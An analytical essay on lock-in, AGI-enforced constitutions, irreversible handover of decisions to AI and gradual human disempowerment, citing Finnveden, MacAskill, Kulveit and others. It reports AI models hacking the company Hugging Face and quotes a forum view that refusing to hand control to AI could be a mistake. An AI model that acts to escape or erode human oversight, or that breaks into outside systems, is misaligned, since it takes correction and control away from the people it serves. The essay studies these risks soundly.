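### The cost of giving up a choice

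If people will learn more about the consequences later, an irreversible choice now has a disadvantage even when it may turn out well, because they won't be able to use what they learn. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher proved this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), a paper on developing natural land. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open option value or, more precisely, quasi-option value, and it exists even for people who don't mind risk.

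Suppose a society can hand its public decisions to an AI now or wait one period. Handing them over brings a gain of 2 in the first period. In the second period it brings a gain of 10 or a loss of 8 with equal probability, and everyone learns which before that period begins. Keeping control is worth 0 in each period.

| Choice | First period | Second period, good news | Second period, bad news | Average total |
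|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over now, with no way back | 2 | 10 | −8 | 3 |
| Hand over now, with a way back | 2 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Never hand over | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A government that compares only handing over control now with never doing so will hand over now, because the expected value is 3 rather than 0. Waiting would be better, with an expected value of 5. Being unable to reverse the handover lowers its expected value by 4, which is the one-half chance of bad news multiplied by the loss of 8. An irreversible handover now would be justified only if the first-period gain were more than 4.

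The advantage of waiting depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the society will get the information whether or not it acts. If people could learn how the AI governs only by letting it govern, waiting would be worth 1 on average, and a small reversible trial would be more useful than delay. The second is that the opportunity will still be there later. If the chance of losing it were above 40%, perhaps because a rival might act first, handing over now would again be better.

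People living under the AI might come to like an arrangement that today's citizens would count as a loss of 8. They would then never reverse it, even if they could, so a planner who judges by today's values should treat the choice as irreversible. Even a good permanent outcome closes off options. Switching on a Gatekeeper, for example, gives up any benefits people might later discover in superintelligence.

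### Does it matter which intelligence comes first?

Williams (2025), in *Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution*, argues that the long-run outcome depends on whether AGI or decentralised collective intelligence (DCI) arrives first. DCI is a network of many semi-autonomous minds that solve problems together without a central controller. Williams argues that the world settles into competition and concentrated power if AGI comes first, and into cooperation if DCI does. In both cases, switching to the other arrangement later becomes "structurally infeasible".

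The argument for the AGI half starts from the premise that companies, armies and governments are likely to build AGI. A capable system with almost any goal has a reason to gather resources. Early leaders would then own the computing infrastructure that later projects need, and cooperation, which requires support from the start, might never catch up. Each step is plausible, and the histories of keyboards and railways show that early leads can last. But Williams reports no simulation or data, and the paper's three mathematical models don't establish the conclusion.

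Williams models the centralisation of intelligence with the equation dS/dt = f(S, λ), where S is how centralised intelligence is and λ stands for outside constraints such as regulation. Williams says that f has thresholds beyond which the world can't turn back, but never specifies f, so the thresholds are assumptions. In the same passage, Williams says that a large enough outside push could reverse the outcome, which would make it hard to reverse rather than irreversible.

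Another is a standard equation from evolutionary game theory, dx/dt = x(1 − x)(P_C − P_D), where x is the share of agents that cooperate, and P_C and P_D are the payoffs from cooperating and not cooperating. If the payoffs are fixed, x rises towards 1 from any starting point above 0 when P_C is higher, and falls towards 0 from any starting point below 1 when P_D is higher. In both cases the order of arrival makes no difference, whereas Williams claims that it does. Order matters if cooperating has the higher payoff only when enough others cooperate. For example, setting P_C − P_D equal to x − 0.4 gives the earlier model of human control, with its threshold at 0.4. Williams describes a feedback like this in words but doesn't put it into the equation.

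In the network model, a newcomer joins the AGI side with a probability equal to that side's share of all connections. If each newcomer adds one connection, the model is a Pólya urn. An early lead persists, but neither side gains a monopoly and there is no critical threshold. Even if AGI starts with nine connections and DCI with one, DCI has a 63% chance of keeping more than 5% of the network in the long run. To produce a monopoly, Williams's model would need stronger feedback, such as a chance of joining that grows with the square of each side's connections. David describes a generalised urn of this type, in which one colour's share approaches 100%.

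Arriving first is also different from gaining an early lead. Sony launched Betamax video recorders before JVC launched VHS, but VHS won. In the account Puffert summarises, JVC shared its system with several large competitors, its group built manufacturing capacity faster, and its tapes were long enough for a whole American football game. A second AGI or DCI with more allies could likewise overtake the first.

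Williams also assumes that each kind of intelligence will behave in a particular way. Several AGIs under different owners might trade with one another, and a decentralised network might exploit people outside it. Williams cites experiments in which agents learn to cooperate when they are "structured correctly", but these show the effect of the rules of interaction, not of which type of system came first. Williams proposes simulations, historical case studies and measurements of real research networks, any of which could begin to test the claim.

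Williams recommends delaying AGI and speeding up DCI. The possibility of an irreversible mistake is some reason to delay AGI, even if the theory is only somewhat likely to be right. But by Williams's own account, a DCI-first world would be just as hard to leave, so rushing into it would also close off options.

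## Lock-in and what could make an outcome last

A civilisation can lose most of its possible futures without entering a state it cannot leave. This would happen, for example, under a world dictator who could resign at any time but never wants to. Definitions of lock-in differ in how they treat such cases.

In Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century lock in*, Holden Karnofsky uses "lock-in" to describe a world where key things, such as who holds power or which religions dominate, stay fixed indefinitely. *Here Are The Pathways* requires only that some feature of the world stay stable for centuries or longer. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The Precipice* (2020) that lock-in happens when key aspects of the future become almost impossible to change.

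*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines lock-in by what an observer could predict. A feature of the long-run future is locked in at a given time if there is notable uncertainty about it before that time and much less afterwards, because far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial probability. The imagined observer has watched millions of civilisations like ours but can't foresee chance events such as the weather. The observer has to know this much because a less informed one could become more certain just by learning something, without any change in the world.

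By this definition, lock-in can happen on a trajectory long before the end state. In the earlier model of human control, which has a threshold at 0.4, a fall from 0.41 to 0.39 locks in the loss of control if there are no outside shocks, even though people still control 39% of important decisions at that point. A locked-in world can also keep changing, like the earlier economy that always returns to its cycle of boom and slump.

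Finnveden and colleagues avoid Ord's definition because it depends on who is able to make a change, and it is hard to say whether beings designed to dislike a change are able to make it. They admit that their own definition treats a ruler's rash first guess about the ideal society the same as the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time and would still listen to new arguments.

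MacAskill prefers his own term, "persistent path-dependence". In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he explains that "lock-in" suggests a trap with no exit, whereas some of the most important cases involve powerful people who could change society but keep choosing not to. He also sees no sharp line between lock-in and other strong effects of early events. His term covers effects that meet three conditions:

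1. They could easily not have happened if history had gone differently.
2. They last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, assuming that this is long.
3. They predictably change the expected value of the future, even the very distant future.

The Sun's eventual destruction of the Earth fails the first condition, because it doesn't depend on anything in human history. The QWERTY keyboard probably fails the second. A railway gauge that lasted a million years would meet the first two but fail the third, because almost nothing of value depends on the distance between the rails.

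### An AGI that enforces a constitution

In 1937 President Getúlio Vargas declared Brazil's three-year-old constitution void, which would have prevented his re-election the following year, and replaced it with one that gave him more power. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) treats ambitious leaders like Vargas as a main threat to constitutions. A written constitution depends on people to defend it, and few Brazilians were ready to do so.

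Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could end this dependence. MacAskill condenses their argument into four steps, starting with a hegemon (a dominant country, company, alliance or world government) that wants to make a constitution permanent.

The hegemon first aligns an AGI to understand the constitution and have the goal of enforcing it. Unlike a text, a stored mind can answer questions that the constitution's writers never considered, and its makers could discuss thousands of difficult cases with it in advance. Nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI reliably, but Finnveden and colleagues think a hegemon would face an easier version of the problem. The AGI would need only roughly human-level ability. It wouldn't have to compete with unaligned systems, because the hegemon could ban them, and the AGI's values would only have to be close to those of its makers.

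The hegemon then empowers the AGI. It could let the AGI run the country, or build every military and police robot to obey the constitution and refer unclear cases to the AGI. The robots would also watch for attempts to build disloyal machines, so a president who wanted to do what Vargas did would have no army to help him.

The third step is to copy the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and store them in many places. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between two checks. If the system keeps three copies of each bit and restores the majority value at every check, an error occurs only if at least two of the copies flip between checks, which has a probability of about three in a trillion. With five copies, the probability is about one in a hundred thousand trillion. This works only if the errors are independent. A meteor could destroy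 every copy in one building, so the copies have to be far apart.

The last step is to check the AGIs in use against the stored original. An AGI that governs has to learn about the world, and learning might change its values, so the hegemon reloads the original from time to time and has it examine the later versions. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what the US Constitution means. Finnveden and colleagues also suggest precautions such as resetting working systems often and giving several copies of the original different accounts of the same dispute to see whether they agree.

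This last step seems the weakest. The original has to learn about a changed world before it can judge a new case, and by then it is no longer quite the original. If it gives a surprising ruling, it may be hard to tell whether its values have drifted or it has responded correctly to new facts. A vote among copies removes random errors, but an argument that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others too.

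An institution that feared such arguments could ban philosophy, or even stop all technological and social change so that new cases never arose. Finnveden and colleagues point out that even an incoherent set of values might survive this way. A dogmatic regime would accept these bans more readily than a society that wanted to keep learning would, so they may preserve bad worlds somewhat more easily than good ones.

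Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that AGI can be kept faithful than they are about the rest of their argument. They know of no specific, credible objection to total stability, but they can't exclude every source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation could be stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could simply stagnate. They focus on whether such stability is feasible and discuss only briefly whether anyone would want to bring it about.

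The argument also depends on the institution starting out with uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then build far more loyal AGIs than its opponents could, and at the extreme assign one to watch each person. In 2022, renting eight chips that could together do about as much computation as a human brain cost around $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year for each person watched. Finnveden and colleagues expect this price to fall a lot, and they doubt a dominant institution would need so much surveillance. It might only have to stop people from building extremely destructive weapons or leaving for regions of space it didn't yet govern.

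Countries could do something similar without a hegemon. MacAskill suggests that two countries could sign a treaty and have AGIs enforce it, if each could verify that the other's military and police machines were loyal to the treaty.

On the map, such a world scores low on human control if the constitution settles every important question. But one of Finnveden and colleagues' example goals is to ensure that people make future decisions democratically. An AGI with this goal would leave people free to change anything except the democratic process. This is probably about as close to full human control as a permanent arrangement can get. The same four steps would work equally well to make a tyrant's constitution permanent.

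### Other ways to remove the causes of change

MacAskill describes six other developments that could make a society's values last. Each would remove something that has brought down regimes or changed their values in the past, and each could preserve a bad outcome as easily as a good one.

| Development | Source of past change it removes | Good world it could preserve | Bad world it could preserve |
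|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | The death of rulers | The founders of a free society stay to protect it | A tyrant never dies |
| Designed successors | New generations with different values | Everyone inherits tolerance | Everyone inherits devotion to the tyrant |
| Self-modification | People changing their minds | Leaders make their own honesty permanent | Zealots make their own faith unshakeable |
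| Technological maturity | Inventions that shift power or values | No new weapon upsets a fair peace | No new tool helps the oppressed |
| Concentrated power | Rivalry between states, companies and ideologies | No invader threatens a democratic world government | No free country exists to oppose a world dictator |
| Defence dominance | Conquest | Small free states stay independent | Cruel states are safe from liberation |

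The evidence on how much **immortality** would contribute to lock-in is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which indicates that if dictators didn't age, they would stay in power only four years longer on average. The two claims are compatible, because a new leader can bring new ideas even if the old one would soon have lost power had he lived.

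Sandberg's result makes sense if dictators face several dangers at once, because small risks from separate causes roughly add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regime has a 1% chance per year of ending through its leader's death, another 1% through a coup and another 1% through invasion. It would last about 33 years on average. Removing the risk of the leader's death would raise the average to 50 years, and removing coups as well would raise it to 100. The regime would last indefinitely only if all three risks were removed. This explains why MacAskill's developments would matter much more in combination. In his example, Stalin uploads his mind and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, which would deal with coups as well as death.

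MacAskill expects most new beings after AGI to be AIs, and their makers will be able to choose what these **designed successors** want. A dictator might not need a secret police, because citizens who were made to love the regime would never rebel. They might also be very content, in which case a map that measured wellbeing by satisfaction would place them near the top. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, well-meaning parents who choose their children's values could end it, even in a free society.

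Strong **self-modification** would let people do this to themselves. Someone could choose to obey a religious teacher and also choose to want to keep obeying, which would make them unlikely to undo the change. MacAskill thinks social pressure could spread the practice well beyond extremists if people had to prove their loyalty by making their beliefs permanent.

**Technological maturity** is the point at which a civilisation has made all the major inventions it could ever make. New technology has often changed values as well as power. Agriculture brought larger groups together and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. Changes driven by new technology would stop at maturity, and would probably slow down earlier as fewer inventions remained. MacAskill expects AGI to drive many of these inventions within years or decades, which could make the period before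 maturity extremely unstable.

**Concentrated power** removes outside enemies. Nazi Germany fell after twelve years because it lost a world war, but a world government would have no rival state to defeat it. Its people would also have no foreign country to compare with their own. Caplan argues that seeing richer and happier societies abroad made Soviet party members lose faith in their system. A singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, could be good or bad. MacAskill thinks it is more likely to be bad if it is a dictator, because the people most likely to win that position are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and because a dictator need never listen to anyone who disagrees.

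**Defence dominance** means that defending territory is much easier, and takes far fewer resources, than conquering it. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. At technological maturity there would be no new weapons left to invent, so a defensive advantage could last. MacAskill thinks this could happen in space. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever gets them first can keep them. Giving them to the first to arrive would favour the groups that are most powerful at the time, while auctioning them would favour the richest. This allocation could happen soon after AGI, since he estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way.

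In a comment on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's essay, one reader asks what happens if several immortal institutions with conflicting values fight. Natural selection might then determine which values survive, and the future would be no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth. A strong advantage for defenders would prevent this, because the losers would still keep their territory. Without that advantage, making each institution internally stable may not be enough to make an outcome last.

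### Lock-in escape velocity

Rulers could stay in power indefinitely by extending their hold in stages, without having a permanent plan at the start. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a new world government who can make themselves very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", because each secure period lasts long enough for them to prepare a longer one.

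Finnveden and colleagues give three reasons why lock-in is easier to reach gradually. At the start, rulers don't have to bear the full burden of stability, have all the technology for it, or decide what they want to make permanent. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* adds that a group might at first want only to stay in power, then later start fixing particular laws or values, so that lock-in happens without anyone having planned it. The post also describes a benign version, in which a society takes a month to reflect and then decides whether it needs longer.

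MacAskill doesn't put a number on "very likely". If the first period lasts 10 years, each later one is twice as long as the one before, and the chance of failure in each is 5%, the rulers have a 95% chance of lasting 10 years, a 90% chance of lasting 30 and an 86% chance of lasting 70. Their chance of lasting a billion years is about 25%, because that takes only 27 periods (0.95^27). If the chance of failure were instead 5% in every decade, their chance of lasting even a thousand years would be 0.6%.

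This regime may well outlast the Earth, but it is still only metastable because its chance of failure stays the same in every period. The rulers do much better if their chance of failure also halves from each period to the next.

| Chance of failure in successive periods | Survives 10 periods (about 10,000 years) | Survives 27 periods (about 1.3 billion years) | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
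| 5%, 5%, 5%, … | 60% | 25% | 0% |
| 5%, 2.5%, 1.67%, … (5% divided by the number of the period) | 86% | 82% | 0% |
| 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … (halving) | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The second row shows that a falling hazard doesn't always give an outcome a chance of lasting for ever. Let q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on be the chances of failure in successive periods, each below 1. The chance of surviving for ever is above zero only if q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + … adds up to a finite number. In the halving case the sum is 10%. In the second row the terms go to zero too slowly, so their sum grows without limit.

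The proof starts from the chance of surviving n periods, which is the product (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ). Since 1 − q is never more than e^(−q), the product is at most e^(−(q₁ + … + qₙ)), which goes to zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, then after some period the remaining terms add up to less than 1. The chance of failing in any of those later periods is at most their sum, so the chance of surviving them all is above zero, and the finite number of earlier periods can't reduce it to zero.

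The risk from natural disasters might not fall over time. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or causing a permanent collapse. If the rulers could not reduce this risk, it would reach about 8% in the fourteenth period, which lasts 82,000 years, and would keep roughly doubling after that. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a civilisation run by AIs would be much safer, because the AIs wouldn't catch diseases and could use nuclear power if dust blotted out the Sun. But it might still meet a stronger alien civilisation, and it would eventually run out of usable energy. No regime can last for ever, and a regime's hazards matter mainly while there is something left to control.

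The hardest part of the argument to establish is that 10 years of secure power would be enough to secure 20. Many rulers have had ten secure years, but none gained permanent control. MacAskill answers that AGI would provide means that earlier rulers lacked, and that escape velocity may already be possible if AGI is only years or decades away. He suggests that the founders of the United States may have achieved it, since their values could last for an extremely long time if their country wins the race to superintelligence and builds AGI-enforced institutions on liberal principles. The point of no return would then have come centuries before anyone had the technology to make those values permanent.

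### Do early effects wash out?

Many people doubt that anyone can predictably influence the distant future, because they expect later events to overwhelm the effects of anything done today. The history of constitutions gives some support to this objection, since many did not last even though their writers usually wanted them to.

Elkins and colleagues found that 792 constitutional systems in independent states from 1789 onwards lasted an average of 17 years. They estimated that half of all constitutions end by age 18 and that only 19% reach 50. If the risk of ending were the same every year and half survived to 18, about 15% would reach 50, so the risk falls only a little with age. Even a long-lived constitution can be replaced, as Sweden's was in 1974 after 165 years.

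Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton report in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half of constitutions last more than nineteen years. An excerpt from the same book in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) says the hazard peaks at age fifteen, when about 27 per 1,000 constitutions end each year, and falls to about 20 per 1,000 by age fifty. These figures are inconsistent, because a hazard that never exceeded 27 per 1,000 would leave nearly 60% of constitutions in force at nineteen years. The decline with age is more believable than the exact rates. But even if the hazard stayed at 20 per 1,000, half of the remaining constitutions would end within another 35 years. Nothing in these figures suggests that the hazards add up to a finite number over time.

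Constitutions also lose their original content over time. Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced, but 0.98 between an amended constitution and its earlier text. If each replacement weakened the resemblance by the same factor, the correlation with the original would be about 0.04 after five replacements, which would take less than a century at the average constitution's lifespan.

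Some constitutions last because people can change them. *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (The Local, 2014) describes a paper by Ginsburg and Melton, who found that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had reached 100 years. They attribute the survival of Norway's, then 200 years old, to how easy it is to amend. Lasting through amendment is very different from having an AGI keep the founders' intentions intact, and it may suit a society that wants to keep both its institutions and its control over them.

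Constitutions are an imperfect guide to how long a society stays in one part of the map, because a country's constitution and its distribution of power can change independently. The Dominican Republic had written 29 constitutions since 1844, the most of any country, but Elkins and colleagues describe its regime as consistently authoritarian. Chile's 1980 constitution, which Augusto Pinochet commissioned, remained in force, with major amendments, after the country returned to democracy.

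MacAskill accepts that civilisation has been in constant flux but denies that this must continue. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot. The analogy shows that past flux doesn't prove future flux, but it doesn't show that history will settle. A roulette ball settles because friction takes away its energy, and MacAskill's list of developments is meant to identify what could have a similar effect on society. Past rulers died, depended on soldiers who could desert them and had foreign enemies. All three problems might disappear in a world with AGI.

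This is a good reply to anyone who extends the historical record into the future, but it is less convincing as a prediction. Constitutions lasted 21 years on average up to the First World War and only 12 years afterwards, even though governments gained the telephone, the computer and far better means of surveillance. Elkins and colleagues warn against reading this as a trend, because the two periods differ in other ways. Still, more powerful technology doesn't seem to have made constitutions last longer so far. Finnveden and colleagues also say that their list of past causes of instability isn't meant to be complete, so a world without any of those causes might still change for other reasons.

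They also apply the arithmetic of hazards to flux itself. If a changing society has some fixed chance each year of entering a very stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. If the chance instead falls towards zero and stays there, something has made stable states permanently unlikely, which is itself a minimal kind of stability. The argument doesn't show when a society would enter a stable state, or which one. But anyone who expects flux to last for ever has to explain what keeps preventing its end.

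People who believe that effects wash out often make an exception for human extinction, since it seems to determine whether there is any civilisation at all. MacAskill thinks that another civilisation would probably replace ours. If humans went extinct but most other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than 50%. If no species did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at about 50%. Together, these estimates imply a chance of at most about 25% that the region stays empty. Someone who considered these replacements as good as humanity would therefore value preventing extinction about 75% less than if no replacement were possible.

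The same reasoning applies to AI takeover, because the AIs would probably build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who wants to prevent a takeover for the sake of the distant future must think that one kind of civilisation would predictably be better than another. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow such judgements about humans and AIs but rule them out for, say, futures under American and Chinese dominance.

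MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than the risks of extinction and AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. If there were only two possible futures, a fall of a third would mean their odds changing from 50:50 to about 79:21, in favour of one or the other. He reached the estimate by judgement, without a model or dataset. It rests partly on his view that AGI will probably arrive this century and will more likely than not bring explosive technological and industrial growth. In the summary of his essay, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at more than one in three. Someone who accepted every mechanism he describes but expected AGI much later, or doubted that anyone could keep its goals fixed, could reasonably estimate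 a much smaller fall.

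## Drift between quadrants and the gradual loss of human control

Rulers who lock in an outcome usually want to keep power or protect a set of values. But a society can also move between quadrants by drift, a gradual change that no one chooses as a whole. A company lets an AI choose its suppliers because the AI chooses better, a ministry lets one draft regulations because the drafts arrive sooner, and a lonely person talks to one in the evenings. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that each decision can be reasonable even if together they weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions and revise goals.

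*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an incremental loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. It argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its civilisation this way, even if no AI seizes power and AI capabilities never jump suddenly.

### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that today's institutions give people a fair amount of what they want. People steer these institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also without trying, because the institutions can't run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think the unintended influence may matter more, and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

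In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and workers have earned about 60% of GDP for over a century. The economy is therefore mostly people making things for other people. A café serves its customers because they have money, and most of them have money because someone needs their work.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator depends on police who could refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states" as examples of what happens when this dependence weakens. These states live on oil revenue or similar income rather than taxes, so their governments can ignore most of the population as long as they keep the army and the elite loyal.

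Culture depends on people because beliefs and customs have always needed human minds to spread. An ideology that ruined its followers therefore tended to disappear with them. This never prevented harmful ideologies, but it limited the damage they could do.

AI could remove all of these dependencies. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to know which sum to do. An AI that could do nearly all cognitive work would take the new tasks too. Companies that insisted on human oversight would lose business to those that didn't, and employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for staff that don't apply to software. People would also stop learning skills they expected AI to take over, which would speed up the replacement. A government could then draw most of its revenue from AI companies and keep order with machines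 that never disobey. Harmful ideas could spread from one AI to another even if they hurt the people who believed them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state cannot be relied on to restrain the economy, or public opinion to restrain the state, because institutions can influence each other for harm as easily as for good. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape both government policy and attitudes to smoking. Fixing a problem in one institution can also move it to another. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can afford to live, but they come to depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

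The loss would be hard to reverse because people would lose the means they have used to correct institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls it "effectively irreversible", which in practice means people would be unable to reverse it even if they wanted to. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), by Subramanyam Sahoo, adds that institutions become less able to exercise human judgement each time they bypass it. Eventually people can still vote but lack the expertise and standing to contest the machines' decisions.

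*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models gradual loss of control mathematically for one person with an AI adviser. It compares what the person could have achieved alone at the start with what they achieve as they come to rely on the adviser, judging both by the person's original goals. As reliance grows, the person can guarantee less for themselves without the adviser, even though their goals haven't changed. The result holds only under an assumed condition, and nobody has yet shown how often real advice meets it.

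In the earlier model of human control, replacing people would raise the threshold above 0.4. If it rose to 0.6 and a shock then cut control to 0.45, control would fall to zero instead of recovering. Until such a shock, people might have as much control as before.

### A path that rises before it falls

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may get richer while directing a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a world that looks wealthy. A society that went through relative and then absolute disempowerment would start in the top right of the map, move up and to the left, and only later move down.

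Wages could follow a similar course. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simplified model in which the fraction of tasks that AI can't do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. This is probably because a much larger economy depends on the remaining human tasks, so employers pay well for them until there are too few to employ all the available workers.

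Rising prices could leave people worse off even if their incomes kept growing. In the invented example below, output triples and people's share of total spending halves every decade. AI-run companies do the rest of the spending. People and companies spend the same fraction of their budgets on land, so people's share of the land equals their share of spending.

| Years from now | Total output | People's share of spending and land | People's total spending |
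|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| 10 | 300 | 40% | 120 |
| 20 | 900 | 20% | 180 |
| 30 | 2,700 | 10% | 270 |
| 40 | 8,100 | 5% | 405 |

If growing enough food takes 8% of the land, people run short of food early in the fourth decade, when they are spending nearly four times as much as at the start. They could delay this by outbidding the companies. But if the companies spend a tenth of their budgets on land, people run short in the seventh decade even if they spend everything they have on land.

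After 20 years, people's spending would have more than doubled, and they would have two and a half times as much land as they needed for food. The dot for that year would be higher than today's, but its position would not show that people's share was halving every decade.

The loss of control might not show up on the map either. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Its politicians still pass the laws, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. If the mapmaker measured control by formal powers, the map would show wellbeing rising and human control unchanged.

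People in this world could still be living well because of old laws and habits, even after institutions had stopped needing people. The land example depends on the same protection. If people owned the farmland and the state enforced their title, AI-run companies couldn't take it by offering a higher price. But a state that depended on those companies for revenue would have less reason to enforce that title.

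### How strong are the premises?

A forum essay, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, questions whether today's institutions serve people as well as the gradual disempowerment argument assumes. If they don't, people have less to lose. But the essay also raises the concern that a public whose ability to recognise a problem has already declined may be unable to organise a response, which would make drift more likely.

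The claim that institutions serve people largely because they need them is probably partly true. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, although pensioners vote and have working relatives. Norway was a democracy long before it found North Sea oil in 1969 and has remained one, so oil income may do less damage where strong institutions come first. But the Norwegian state still needs its citizens, who work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

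Ownership might protect people who no longer earn wages, since anyone with shares in AI companies would benefit from their growth. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's objection that England's landed aristocrats held a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats didn't starve, so the example is better evidence for losing control than for losing wellbeing.

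*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response on an AI safety forum, offers a guess that this kind of outcome is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. One reason for optimism is that people may be able to deal with gradual problems as they appear, whereas a coup may be obvious only when it is too late to stop. Honest and competent AI advisers could also warn people where current trends were leading.

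This is a good objection to the idea that people would fail to notice. It is weaker against the claim that they would fail to act, because a country that gave up AI's benefits on its own could fall behind the others. Whether people's values can survive when their labour can't compete is a separate question.

### Would people fight back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes the decline worse. He makes the same complaint about a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller AI harms accumulate until society collapses. He argues that people in both scenarios just watch as their position gets worse, whereas real societies interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight.

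Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, film and television writers in the United States went on strike, in part to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that AI now threatens highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. He also cites reactance theory, according to which people who feel a freedom is under threat become motivated to restore it.

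Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence. The outcome could vary from place to place. The European Union might cushion job losses better than the United States, and China's government could control both the technology and the public debate about it. He therefore expects many different paths rather than one worldwide decline. He uses "social singularity" for an upheaval that people bring about because they expect superintelligence. Such an upheaval could redirect or stop the development of superintelligence before it arrives.

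Events in September 2026 partly fit this picture. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the heads of several AI companies urged slower development after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". OpenAI had already paused some training after its models hacked the startup Hugging Face. But the effort to slow development met a backlash from President Trump, who called fears about the technology "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

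Jedlička overstates the complaint about feedback, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, revolution, elections and soldiers who refuse orders. Their main claim is that AI would weaken all of these checks. The two sides actually disagree about whether people would use the checks while they still worked.

The best reply to Jedlička is that resistance works largely because those in power depend on people, and AI removes that dependence. The writers' strike hurt the studios because they still needed writers. A studio with good enough AI scripts could wait out a strike indefinitely. Workers have the most bargaining power early on, when wages may be rising and few people have a reason to revolt. By the time most people have a grievance, machines may do the policing and strikes may no longer hurt employers.

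People might never object to some losses of control. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that people notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop counting, but not when AI changes their culture, because culture shapes what they want. This would explain a lack of backlash, but it is hard to test because people who are truly content and people whose wants have shifted to suit the system would give the same survey answers.

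In line with this reply, Jedlička concedes that governments might suppress a revolt and come out stronger, and that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest broke out. His critique is therefore a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it offers little evidence about where a society would end up. Early resistance would matter most if it produced protections that still worked after people had lost their bargaining power, such as ownership rights or a legal veto over AI decisions.

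### Living well without control

Human control can fall without lowering wellbeing. Kulveit and colleagues accept that relative disempowerment might leave people living at least as well as they do now. They still consider it an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources to its own ends. Someone who cares only about how well people live could reject this judgement about the value of control.

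*Gradual Disempowerment* shows how people could lose the protection that comes from being useful. They might gain another source of protection if the AIs in charge had human welfare as a goal. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and argues that aligned AI could be much better in every respect. It warns that refusing to hand over control could be "a grave mistake". It adds that a handover might even increase people's effective control, but this is true only if the AI would change course when people asked it to; otherwise, people would get good results without controlling them.

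Such a world would last only if the AI's goal included human wellbeing for its own sake, stayed fixed, and rested on a correct idea of what wellbeing is. The AI would also have to avoid losing power to a rival with other goals. The methods that Finnveden and colleagues propose for keeping a constitution in force might help keep the goal fixed, but they would also preserve any mistake in it.

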